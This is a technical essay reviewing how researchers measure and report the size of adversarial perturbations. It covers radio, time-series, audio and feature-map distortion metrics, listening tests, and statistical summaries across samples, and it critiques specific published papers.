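A radio receiver typically stores each reading as two numbers, which together give the strength and phase of the wave. They can be treated as one point in a plane, and the squared size of a change is then the squared distance between two points. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the energies:

$$\mathrm{PSR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i|r_i|^2}{\sum_i|x_i|^2}$$

The PSR is minus the SNR as defined for images and sound, but radio engineers use "SNR" for the strength of a transmission relative to natural noise. If a radio paper reports an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −20 dB, the noise is usually 10 dB below the signal and the attacker's change is another 10 dB below the noise. Reading that SNR as the size of the attack would overstate the change by a factor of more than three.

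The ratio also depends on where the engineer measures it. If the genuine signal loses 80 dB on its way to the receiver and the signal from a closer attacker loses only 60 dB, the PSR at the receiver is 20 dB higher than the ratio of the transmitted powers.

Error vector magnitude (EVM) compares a received signal with an ideal one. A digital transmitter encodes bits by choosing among a fixed set of points, for example 16 points in a square grid. The receiver corrects for timing, gain and phase, and measures how far each received point yₖ lies from the ideal point sₖ:

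$$\mathrm{EVM}=100\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k|y_k-s_k|^2}{\sum_k|s_k|^2}}$$

EVM includes natural noise as well as the attack. If noise alone gives an EVM of 10%, adding an unrelated perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB raises it to 14%, although the perturbation's own relative distortion is 10%. The receiver's corrections can also hide a change. Rotating the phase of every reading by 10 degrees gives a relative distortion of 17%, but a receiver that corrects the phase will show almost no increase in EVM. Some instruments divide by the magnitude of the outermost ideal point instead of the RMS of all the ideal points, which lowers an EVM of 10% to 7.5% for the 16-point grid.

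### TSFool's ratio: dividing by the range of the data

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, attack classifiers of time series, and they propose a different divisor. They first give the usual ratio, which is the relative distortion, and then their own "Domain Perturbation Ratio":

$$\rho=\frac{\|r\|}{\|x\|}\qquad \rho^*=\frac{\|r\|}{\sum_{i}\left\|\max(X^{(i)})-\min(X^{(i)})\right\|}$$

Here X⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the values of all the series in the dataset at time step i. They argue that time series often have large values that vary only within a narrow band, so relative distortion understates the change, as it does for the stored ECG. Suppose the traces in the dataset span 300 units at an average time step, and an attacker moves every value by 6 units. The domain ratio is 2% whether or not the recorder adds 1,024.

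The double bars are ambiguous, but Wang and colleagues probably measured the length of the change at each time step and added these lengths up. For a single channel, the ratio is then the average absolute change divided by the average range, which is close to a range-normalised distortion but without the squaring. On a dataset with two channels, they report ratios of 24.5%, 25.9% and 29.0% for one attack under three ways of measuring length. These figures would differ far more if each length were taken over the whole series. If the bars did mean the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the ratio would also shrink as the series got longer, because the top of the fraction grows with √n and the bottom with n. The same change would then give 0.2% on a series of 100 values and 0.02% on one of 10,000.

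The ratio solves the offset problem, but it depends on the dataset. One faulty recording can widen the range at every step and shrink the ratio for all the other series. The ranges will also be wide throughout if the heartbeats start at different moments, because nearly every time step will then contain someone's main spike. Because the formula adds up all the ranges before dividing, a change of 30 units counts the same in a flat stretch where traces differ by only 30 units as in a spike where they differ by 600.

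### One altered point in a plotted series

Wang and colleagues use two pictures to illustrate how sensitive time series are. In one, an attack changes a single pixel of a photograph by 37.72%, and the change is hard to find. In the other, changing a single ECG reading by the same percentage produces an obvious spike. They call this a toy case, and it does not measure how often people notice such changes.

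Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) agree in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, comparing a change to one point of a series to a change to a whole line of an image. The difference in the number of values partly supports this analogy. The ECGs in this dataset have 96 readings, so changing one by 0.3772 gives an RMS of 0.038. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change to all three colours of one pixel gives 0.0017, and changing an entire row gives 0.025. RMS distortion therefore captures part of the difference between the ECG plot and the photograph, while the L-infinity distance is the same for both. Neither measure captures the effect of plotting, where a line joins neighbouring readings and viewers judge each value by its height.

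Gu and colleagues also argue that the speed of a change matters, because people easily see a shift in level on a plot but mistake rapid oscillation for noise. Their attack therefore converts the perturbation into a sum of slow and fast waves, deletes the slow ones, and scales up the rest to restore the original L2 distance. Because this step leaves L2 and RMS distortion unchanged, neither measure can show whether it helped. The paper reports L2 distances about 17.4% smaller than those of earlier attacks with comparable success. This is evidence that the perturbations are smaller, but the paper supports its claim about visibility only with intuition and example plots.

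Wang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60 plots of altered ECGs among groups of unaltered ones. In each of seven questions, the volunteers compared two altered versions of the same ECG, one made by TSFool and the other by PGD, a standard iterative attack, and chose which better fitted the ECG's original class. TSFool received 396 of the 455 votes and PGD 45, with 14 neutral. Wang and colleagues credit their "Camouflage Coefficient", which compares an altered series' distance from the centre of its own class with its distance from the centre of the wrong class. But TSFool's changes were also much smaller across their ten main datasets, with an average domain ratio of 4.6% against 22.7% for PGD, so the volunteers may have preferred the TSFool versions because they were less distorted.

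In a separate test, volunteers decided whether TSFool's series looked more like the original class or the class that the model had wrongly chosen. They favoured the original class in five of seven cases, and by 258 votes to 164 overall. Volunteers were not asked in either test whether a trace had been tampered with. The paper does not describe the volunteers as clinicians, and a cardiologist would also have to judge whether the trace still supports the same diagnosis.

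### Raw signals and preprocessed signals

Programs usually process a time signal before a network receives it, and attack software often alters the processed version. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, show that the altered version may not correspond to any signal a sensor could record. They studied a network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two monitors record particle losses, and the network classifies windows of the two signals. For each window, a program first subtracts each signal's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and adds zeros at the front to bring the length to 630.

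Suppose a window contains the readings 10, 12, 14 and 16. Normalisation turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker adds 0.3 to the last value, the mean becomes 0.075. No raw signal can produce the altered list, because normalisation always gives a mean of 0. Fink and colleagues prove that such impossible inputs exist arbitrarily close to every normalised window whose readings vary. Normalising the altered list again gives one that a raw signal can produce, but its RMS distance from the original normalised window drops from 0.15 to 0.074, and it may no longer fool the network.

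The network classified 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly. The researchers first let a standard attack alter the normalised values directly, with one limit for everything and no protection for the added zeros. The software reported that only 9.5% of windows withstood this attack. They then reconstructed the raw signals and counted an attack as successful only if the change was plausible for these sensors and still altered the label. By that count, 76.7% of windows withstood the attack, so about 200 of the reported successes did not hold under realistic conditions. When they built the preprocessing and a realistic noise model into the attack, the software's figure and the checked figure were both 79.4%.

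Distortion measured after preprocessing can also be zero when the raw signal has changed enormously, because doubling every raw reading, or adding 1,000 to each, leaves the normalised window unchanged. Padding a window of 210 readings to 630 with zeros lowers its RMS distortion by a factor of √3. Where windows overlap, the same raw reading takes a different normalised value in each. Fink and colleagues dealt with this by adding a single change to the raw recording and following its effect through consecutive windows, which gives one distortion to report for the whole recording.

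### Listening tests

The number of people who notice an adversarial sound depends partly on what they are asked. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) asked listeners three questions about two kinds of attack, both designed to keep working after playback in a room. One kind used masking, which places the change where louder sounds of similar pitch should hide it.

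| Question and answer counted | Without masking | With masking | Clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (yes) | 100% | 83% | 6% |
| Which of two clips is the original? (correct) | 97% | 89% | |
| Are the two clips identical? (no) | 95% | 71% | |

Listeners judged the masked version less distorted 91% of the time, but most of them still heard noise in clips that the paper's title describes as imperceptible.

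Gentler attacks can be nearly imperceptible. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) used an ABX test, in which a listener hears two different clips and decides which one a third clip matches. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment judged 12 pairs of five-second clips. Their average accuracy was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, but the lower bound was 47.8%, and the paper says a less conservative test might find a significant difference. It calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right for such a small group.

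Results from other test designs are harder to interpret. In the *GhostWord* test, 20 people listened to 50 recordings and tried to pick the altered word from three candidates, or answered "none". They were right 42.4% of the time, which *GhostWord* describes as only modestly above chance. Chance is 25% for someone who uses all four answers equally and 33% for someone who never says "none". If listeners always chose correctly when they heard the change and guessed when they didn't, they heard it in roughly 14% to 23% of trials. But every recording contained an altered word, so the test did not measure how often people would suspect an unaltered recording. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) avoided this problem by including 9 identical pairs among the 30 that its 35 listeners compared.

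Listening test results also depend on what listeners know and see. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) recruited 25 colleagues and friends, and its online player displayed a small picture of each waveform, so they could in principle have spotted a change by eye. *GhostPrefix* (2026) told its 20 participants that they would hear ordinary environmental sounds, mixed the attack sounds with real alarms and door knocks, and asked how natural and how unusual each clip seemed. This tests whether a sound arouses suspicion, and even a clearly audible sound can pass. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) asked paid online workers to rate the quality of 25 clips, and its method scored 1.35 to 1.75 points above three competitors, but this comparison does not show how many people noticed the attack.

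In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested SNR against listeners' judgements. They altered ten-second music clips in six ways to make 18,000 pairs, and 200 volunteers rated how similar the two clips in each pair sounded. The rank correlation between SNR and the ratings was only 0.18, where 1 means both put the pairs in the same order. When volunteers instead chose which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original, the correlation was 0.26. The best existing measure, which compares features from a network trained on music, reached 0.44 on this second task.

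Two of the six alterations, changes to a clip's speed and pitch, put SNR at a particular disadvantage. They move the clip's waves out of step with the original, so the SNR falls sharply even if the music sounds much the same, as with the digit that moves one pixel sideways. The correlation for added noise alone could well be higher. The noise levels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues limit the L2 length of one kind of noise to between 0.01 and 1 times the RMS of the music. Taken literally, with 160,000 values per clip, this means an SNR of at least 52 dB. If they meant the RMS of the noise, the limits correspond to SNRs from 40 dB down to 0 dB.

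In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed any offset from different audio perturbations, scaled them all to an RMS of 4, and had 112 student volunteers rate how noticeable the noise was, from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7. Clean audio scored 1.17 on average. Their own attack, a slow wave between 5 and 20 hertz, scored 1.33, and the other perturbations all scored at least 3.75. Human hearing conventionally starts at about 20 hertz, and less than 0.1% of the slow wave's energy was above that, compared with almost 99% or more for the others. The audible part of the slow wave was therefore about 31 dB weaker than theirs, although the RMS was the same.

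The contrast may be partly due to the equipment. The volunteers used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a laptop or phone loudspeaker may not reproduce such low frequencies at full strength. They also give no unit for the RMS of 4, which would exceed the maximum on a scale from −1 to 1. But the direction of the result agrees with what is known about hearing, and it is the reverse of what Gu and colleagues expect for plots. A slow wave that a listener misses could be the first thing a person notices when looking at the waveform.

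## Measuring changes to feature maps

To find the perturbation of a feature map, a researcher saves one layer's output for the original x and for the altered sample x′, then subtracts one from the other, as with images. LPIPS, an image-comparison score, also compares feature maps, but it does so to predict how different two images look to people. Here the aim is to measure distortion in the feature map itself. Feature maps have no standard scale, natural zero or human viewer, so their distortion figures are harder to interpret than those for pixels.

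### From the input to an inner layer

In a typical layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. An activation function then transforms the result. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose two units have weighted sums of 1 and −3 for the original input. If an attack raises the first sum to 1.5, the relative distortion is 0.16 before ReLU. After ReLU, the original values are 1 and 0, so the same change of 0.5 gives a relative distortion of 0.5. If the attack instead raises the second sum from −3 to −1, the relative distortion is 0.63 before ReLU and zero after it. ReLU never increases the norm of a perturbation, but it can reduce the norm of the original by a larger factor, so authors need to state whether they measured distortion before or after the activation function.

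The weights limit how much a perturbation can grow in one layer. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the bound for ReLU networks as

$$\|z_l(x')-z_l(x)\|_2\le \sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|z_{l-1}(x')-z_{l-1}(x)\|_2$$

where z_l is the output of layer l, W_l holds its weights, and σ_max is the largest factor by which those weights can stretch any list of values. Nasir and colleagues write that a layer amplifies the perturbation when this factor is above 1. The bound only allows growth, though. A layer that stretches one direction threefold may shrink most others.

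They also propose a vulnerability score for each layer, which is the relative distortion of its output averaged over a batch of samples. They take a high score to mean that the layer amplifies perturbations. But the score includes distortion from earlier layers, so a layer that passes on a large change without amplifying it scores just as high. Comparing each layer's score with that of the previous layer would distinguish the two cases.

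The choice of layer can greatly affect the measured distortion. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature map of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 512 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 positions. The network averages the 49 positions in each channel and computes its class scores from the 512 averages. A perturbation that raises some positions in a channel and lowers others by the same total leaves the average unchanged, even if the perturbation's norm is as large as that of the feature map itself.

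A researcher can measure distortion over the whole feature map or in each channel separately. Suppose one channel has an RMS of 10, another of the same size has an RMS of 0.1, and an attack adds a change with an RMS of 0.1 to only the weaker one. The relative distortion is then 0.01 for the whole map but 1 for the weaker channel. Measuring each channel separately reveals such changes, but the relative distortion is undefined for any channel that ReLU has set entirely to zero, because the divisor is zero.

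### Rewriting a layer without changing the network

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, measure distortion as

$$\mathrm{NRMSE}(f,\tilde f)=\frac{\|\tilde f-f\|_2}{\|f\|_2+\epsilon}$$

where f is the original feature map, f̃ the altered one, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from that constant, this is the relative distortion used for inputs. They chose it because different networks produce features on different scales.

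Those scales are partly arbitrary. If the next layer computes Wf + b, with weights W and bias b, an engineer can rewrite the network in two ways without changing any of its answers:

$$Wf+b=\frac{W}{c}\,(cf)+b\qquad\qquad Wf+b=W(f+a)+(b-Wa)$$

In the first, the layer produces values c times as large and the next layer divides its weights by c. In the second, the layer adds a constant a to its values and the next layer adjusts its bias to cancel it. (In convolutional layers that pad their edges with zeros, the second adjustment needs extra care at the edges.) Here is the effect on a feature map with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, after a change with an RMS of 0.1:

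| Rewriting of the layer | RMS distortion | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Every value multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 5 added to every value | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 subtracted from every value | 0.1 | 0.20 |

All four rows describe the same network, the same attack and the same outputs. As with pixel values, rescaling changes the RMS distortion but not the relative measure, while adding a constant changes only the relative measure. Dividing the RMS distortion by the standard deviation would give 0.2 in every row.

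NRMSE also changes if the engineer rescales the channels by different factors. If two channels of equal size each have an RMS of 1, and the first is altered by a change with an RMS of 0.1, the NRMSE of the whole map is 0.071. Multiplying the first channel by 10 raises the map's NRMSE to 0.0995, and multiplying the second by 10 instead lowers it to 0.00995. The first channel's own NRMSE is 0.1 in all three cases. NRMSE therefore removes differences in overall scale between two networks, but not differences in the relative scales of their channels.

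### Cosine similarity

Many researchers compare feature maps by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For an original f and a perturbation e,

$$\cos(f,f+e)=\frac{f\cdot(f+e)}{\|f\|_2\,\|f+e\|_2}$$

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists value by value and adding up the products. If e is perpendicular to f, then f·e is zero and the numerator is the squared length of f. By Pythagoras, the length of f + e is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. Dividing top and bottom by the squared length of f, and writing r for the NRMSE, gives

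$$\cos(f,f+e)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Random noise with a mean of zero comes close to this case in a large feature map, because the positive and negative products in f·e mostly cancel. An NRMSE of 0.1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.995, an NRMSE of 1 to 0.71, and an NRMSE of 3 to 0.32. Zhao and colleagues object that the similarity hardly distinguishes between large changes. It is also insensitive to small ones, since a tenfold increase in NRMSE from 0.01 to 0.1 only lowers it from 0.99995 to 0.995.

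Cosine similarity does not detect pure rescaling. If an attack multiplies every value in a feature map by a positive factor γ, the similarity stays at 1, while the NRMSE is |γ − 1|. For example, doubling every value gives an NRMSE of 1 but leaves the similarity at 1.

Cosine similarity does not change when a feature map is doubled. Whether this is a flaw depends on the next layer. If that layer first scales its input to a standard length, the doubling has no effect on the output, so cosine similarity does not need to reflect it. If the layer instead computes class scores using only weights, with no biases, every score doubles. The top label stays the same, but the model's confidence in it rises.

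### How the change grows through the layers

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured the relative change at successive layers of Inception v3, an image classifier. They used sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean lengths, and averaged over 30 images whose pixel values an attack had changed by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The change caused by the attack grew towards the top layers, where it was well above the change caused by Gaussian noise.

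Liao and colleagues first defended a classifier with a denoiser, a network trained to restore an image's original pixels before the classifier receives it. This defence failed, and they wanted to know why. For attacks of the same strength that used the target classifier, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164 in the paper's units, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remaining change grew from layer to layer of the classifier, and at the top layer it was nearly as large as it was for undefended images.

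They then trained a denoiser to restore the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, although the denoised images had more pixel distortion than the attacked images. Distortion at the top layer was a much better guide to accuracy than pixel distortion, which is partly to be expected because the label comes directly from the top layer.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also state that the change grows as it passes through the network, citing Liao and colleagues among others. Their own evidence is a visual comparison of feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50, where activity concentrates on the object in the original image but spreads over the background in the altered one. They report difficulty comparing this noise between models, because adding a denoising block changes the size of all the features.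 NRMSE would remove the overall difference in feature size. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, cites Xie and colleagues for the growth, so the only measurement of it among these three papers is the one on 30 images.

Sivamani's method trains a denoiser on the squared errors in three feature maps, dividing each map's total by its number of values. This corrects for differences in the size of the maps but not in the scale of their values, so a layer whose values are ten times as large still counts a hundred times as much.

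Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, tracked adversarial changes to 1,000 images through five classifiers. The change, by their Euclidean measure, stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the final layer, which produces the class scores. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) generally rose in the convolutional layers and fell at the end, except in ResNet V2-50.

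Part of the final jump may come from the formula. Yoon and colleagues describe dividing the Euclidean distance by the number of values, n, rather than by its square root, which makes the measure lower for larger feature maps. If a change has the same RMS in a map of 100,000 values and in a list of 200 class scores, the measure is 22 times as high for the scores. The scores may also be on a larger scale than the features, which would raise the Euclidean distance without affecting the cosine distance.

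Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these measurements in *A Few Large Shifts*. They divided the mean squared change at each layer by that at the layer before, to find how much the change grew at each step. They tested four attacks and three harmless alterations (random cropping, horizontal flipping and random noise) across 12 combinations of dataset and model. For each step, they set a limit at the mean growth under harmless alterations plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its limit in 87.51% of attacked images and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones.

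The step with the most growth accounted for 70.17% of the total on average, but its location varied. On the small images of CIFAR-10, it was usually the last step, which produces the class scores. On ImageNet, it was usually a late block in the two ResNets and the first block in the two VGG networks. Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting.

The first result is less sensitive than the second to how a layer's values are scaled. Multiplying one layer's values by 10 and compensating in the next raises the growth into that layer and lowers the growth out of it, each by a factor of 100. The limits move by the same factors, so the 87.51% would hardly change. The 70.17% could change a great deal, even though the network's outputs would stay the same.

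Flipping an image changes its pixels far more than an attack does. Some of the difference in growth may therefore come from the size of the initial change and not from the attacker's choice of direction.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) avoids the problem of scale by counting active features. It identifies them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's values as features, only a few of which are active at a time. By this count, whether the disturbance grows with depth depends on the attack. In ResNet18, images altered by PGD activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as the originals in the earlier layers and 2.8 times as many in the last block. For the one-step fast gradient sign method, the ratio was about 1.3 in the earlier layers and 1.02 in the last block.

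### A tolerated loss in place of noticing

A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate under stated conditions. Since nobody looks at a feature map, Zhao and colleagues replace the observer with the rest of the network. They count a change as imperceptible if the later layers still perform their task almost as well. In formal terms, they look for the largest perturbation δ that satisfies

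$$\Pr\big(P(f)-P(f+\delta)\le \tau\big)\ge 1-\rho$$

where P is the task performance, such as accuracy, τ is the loss that they tolerate, and ρ is the share of cases in which a larger loss is acceptable.

This kind of substitute is common. According to *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), existing versions of just noticeable difference for machines mainly rely on recognition results, model responses or task performance. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) stays closer to the human version by looking for the smallest change to an image that a model handling both images and text detects.

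"Tolerable" would describe Zhao and colleagues' criterion better than "imperceptible", because a person could pass their test by correctly reading a visibly mottled digit.

To find tolerable changes, Zhao and colleagues train an estimator, a small convolutional network that receives f and produces a perturbation of the same shape. The main network stays fixed. In each round of training, they run its later layers on f and on f + δ, compare the two outputs, and adjust the estimator to reduce

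$$L=\lambda D(f+\delta,f)-\|\delta\|_2$$

The first term penalises differences in output, and the second rewards larger perturbations. For classification, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. It is computed after dividing the class scores by 4, which evens out the probabilities. For object detection and for instance segmentation, which outlines each object, D also compares the predicted boxes or outlines. Once trained, the estimator needs only the feature map to predict a perturbation.

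In this formula, the weight λ takes the place of the tolerated loss τ. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 50 for classification and 200 for the other tasks to bring the two terms to a similar scale. A different λ would produce larger or smaller perturbations, so the result is a compromise between size and harm, not a measured threshold. D compares the output with the network's own earlier answer, not the correct one, so the estimator also learns to preserve the network's mistakes.

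As a check, the predicted perturbation was multiplied by a factor α. For most models, performance stayed stable up to α = 1 and dropped noticeably beyond it. This suggests that the chosen weights give the perturbations a sensible size, at least on average.

### Equal size, unequal effect

Zhao and colleagues compared the estimator's perturbations with Gaussian noise, scaling both to the same NRMSE levels and repeating the noise with five random seeds. They tested six classifiers on ImageNet, and six networks for object detection and segmentation on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Performance was higher with the estimator's perturbations than with the noise for every network and task.

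An appendix plots the classification results against cosine similarity instead of NRMSE. For the stronger classifiers, accuracy levels off once the similarity exceeds a small value, and the two kinds of change give nearly the same accuracy over most of the range. Zhao and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer NRMSE. But if both kinds of change are nearly perpendicular to the features, each NRMSE corresponds to one similarity, so switching measures only stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis and can't remove a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of change.

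On that reading, the flat stretch mainly shows how much random change these classifiers can withstand. A similarity of 0.3 corresponds to a perpendicular change 3.2 times as long as the feature map. Averaging over 49 positions helps explain this tolerance, since it shrinks independent noise by a factor of seven.

A second test used quantisation, which rounds values to multiples of a step size to save storage or bandwidth. If the rounding error is spread evenly between minus and plus half a step, its mean square is the squared step size divided by 12. Zhao and colleagues gave each position in the feature map its own step size, shared by all channels, with larger steps where the estimator's perturbation was large relative to the features. They scaled the steps so that the predicted RMS error equalled a chosen value, called the noise level. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the same step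 sizes among the positions.

These are the accuracies on ImageNet for three sizes of the Swin classifier, with guided steps first and shuffled steps second:

| Noise level | Swin-T | Swin-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 77.5% / 68.1% | 82.4% / 78.5% | 81.6% / 64.6% |
| 2.0 | 72.1% / 55.3% | 81.9% / 69.7% | 77.6% / 47.1% |
| 2.4 | 65.0% / 43.9% | 81.0% / 58.3% | 69.9% / 33.4% |

At a noise level of 2.4, Swin-B kept 69.9% accuracy with guided steps and 33.4% with shuffled ones. Shuffling is a stricter comparison than Gaussian noise because the guided and shuffled steps have the same set of sizes. The noise level is an RMS in each network's own units, so 2.4 may be smaller relative to the features in one network than in the other, and the columns therefore do not show that Swin-S is more robust than Swin-B.

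The test also matches the predicted error, which may differ from the actual error. With a single step size for the whole map, a noise level of 2.4 requires a step of 8.3, which rounds every value between −4.1 and 4.1 to zero. The error in each of these values equals the value's own size, and a larger step would not increase it. Rounding to the nearest multiple of the step never changes a value by more than its own size, so the actual NRMSE cannot exceed 1.

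This may favour the guided version. Its step sizes depend on the perturbation divided by the features, so weak positions will tend to get large steps. For example, two positions might have values of 1 and 10 and step sizes of 8 and 0.9. If the weak position gets the large step, the values become 0 and 9.9, and the NRMSE is 0.10. If the steps are swapped, the values become 0.9 and 8, and the NRMSE is 0.20. The predicted error is the same in both cases. Some of the advantage in the table could therefore come from smaller actual errors, and reporting the NRMSE after rounding would show how much.

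Zhao and colleagues designed their perturbations to be harmless. The comparison with Gaussian noise shows that changes of equal NRMSE can have unequal effects, but it does not show the effect of an attack. An attacker looks for a small change that does as much damage as possible, so a network that withstands a harmless change with an NRMSE of 1 may fail under a far smaller adversarial one.

The estimator also changes the feature map directly, while an attacker who changes the image can only produce feature maps that some image yields. In a ResNet, for instance, the last feature map is the output of a ReLU, so it contains no negative values. The estimator's perturbation can make some values negative, and no image could produce that map.

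## Summarising distortion without hiding the outliers

Attack papers usually test hundreds or thousands of inputs and report one distortion figure for all of them. The RMS formula averages the squared changes within each sample, and researchers then average the results across samples. Either average can hide a large change among many small ones.

### Within one sample

If an attacker changes 1% of the values in an image by 0.3, the RMS distortion is 0.3 × √0.01 = 0.03. Changing every value by 0.03 gives the same result. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 1% of the area is a square of about 22 by 22 pixels, and 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 steps in an image file. The concentrated change could be an obvious patch, while the even one is a faint grain of about 8 steps.

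A second statistic distinguishes the patch from the grain. The L-infinity distance is 0.3 for the patch and 0.03 for the grain, although a single faulty pixel would also raise it to 0.3. The mean absolute change is lower for the patch, at 0.003, than for the grain, at 0.03. Authors can also compute the RMS in small tiles and report the largest value. With 49 tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, a tile that contains the whole patch has an RMS of 0.21, while the grain gives 0.03 in every tile. If the patch sits on a corner where four tiles meet, the largest tile RMS drops to about 0.11, so a sliding window is safer than a fixed grid.

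Published figures show the same effect. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied 20 known attacks, in 23 settings, to six image datasets and computed 24 measures of image similarity or quality. Half were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to an input to set off hidden behaviour that the model has learned. One trigger is a small black-and-white square covering about 1.5% of the image, and another is a ramp of brightness covering 88%. Their mean squared errors, on a scale from 0 to 255, are 333 and 182, which give an RMS over the whole image of 18 steps for the square and 13 for the ramp. Dividing each mean squared error by the share of altered pixels before taking the square root gives the RMS change within the altered area, roughly 150 steps for the square and 14 for the ramp.

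### Across samples

Suppose one attack alters 100 images, 95 with an RMS distortion of 0.005 and five with 0.15. Another attack gives every image a distortion of 0.01225. The pooled RMS in the table is the square root of the average squared distortion. For images of equal size, this equals the RMS of the changes to all their pixel values.

| Summary | 95 images at 0.005, five at 0.15 | All 100 at 0.01225 |
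|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01225 | 0.01225 |
| Median | 0.005 | 0.01225 |
| Pooled RMS | 0.034 | 0.01225 |
| 95th percentile | 0.005 or 0.01225 | 0.01225 |
| 99th percentile | 0.15 | 0.01225 |
| Maximum | 0.15 | 0.01225 |
| Share above 0.03 | 5% | 0% |

The mean does not distinguish the two attacks. The median does, but it makes the one with the outliers look better, and it would stay at 0.005 even if 49 of the 100 images were at 0.15. Statisticians often recommend the median for lopsided data because extreme values hardly affect it, but that is a drawback when the claim is that nobody would notice the change in any of the images.

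A high percentile reveals outliers only if they make up a larger share of the values than the percentile leaves out. Here the outliers make up exactly the 5% that the 95th percentile leaves out, so the result depends on how the software calculates it. One common rule takes the 95th of the 100 sorted values, which is 0.005. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, by default interpolates between the 95th and 96th values and returns 0.01225, the same as the mean.

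The maximum distortion always reflects the worst image in the test, but it tends to grow with the number of images tested. If 1% of all images need a large change, a test on 20 images has an 82% chance of including none of them, while a test on 1,000 will almost certainly include some. Maxima from tests of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and a single corrupted file can determine the result.

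The share of images above a threshold is the easiest of these figures to interpret, provided researchers choose the threshold before they see the results. It also needs a margin of error. If 5 images out of 100 exceed the threshold, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and if none do, it could still be up to about 3%.

Readers who have only an average can calculate the largest possible share of outliers. Images with a distortion of 0.15 or more contribute at least 0.15 times their share to the mean, so with a mean of 0.01225, they can make up at most 0.01225/0.15 = 8.2% of all images. The pooled RMS of 0.0339 gives a tighter limit of (0.0339/0.15)² = 5.1%, close to the true 5%, because squaring gives large distortions more weight. The median alone would allow up to half the images to be outliers.

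The most complete summary is the cumulative curve, which shows for each distortion t the share of samples at or below t:

$$F(t)=\frac{\text{number of samples with distortion}\le t}{N}$$

For the attack with outliers, the curve jumps to 95% at 0.005 and stays there until it jumps to 100% at 0.15. Readers can take the median, any percentile, the maximum and the share above any threshold directly from the curve. They can also compute the mean, which is the area between the curve and the 100% line.

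### When the mean and the median disagree

Some papers publish both. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, compared attacks that learn nothing from the model except its top label. Many of these start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, so the distortion falls as the attacker sends more queries. Here are the mean and median L2 distances for three older attacks on a network called GDAS, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and counting any wrong label as a success:

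| Queries | Boundary Attack, mean / median | Sign-OPT, mean / median | HopSkipJumpAttack, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.717 / 2.626 | 4.159 / 1.331 | 0.756 / 0.674 |
| 2,000 | 2.514 / 2.409 | 3.260 / 0.766 | 0.483 / 0.429 |
| 5,000 | 2.373 / 2.286 | 1.352 / 0.298 | 0.261 / 0.232 |
| 10,000 | 1.106 / 1.015 | 0.250 / 0.176 | 0.189 / 0.168 |

After 2,000 queries, Boundary Attack has a lower mean distortion than Sign-OPT, but Sign-OPT's median is less than a third of Boundary Attack's. This is because Sign-OPT has brought most images close to the originals and left others far away.

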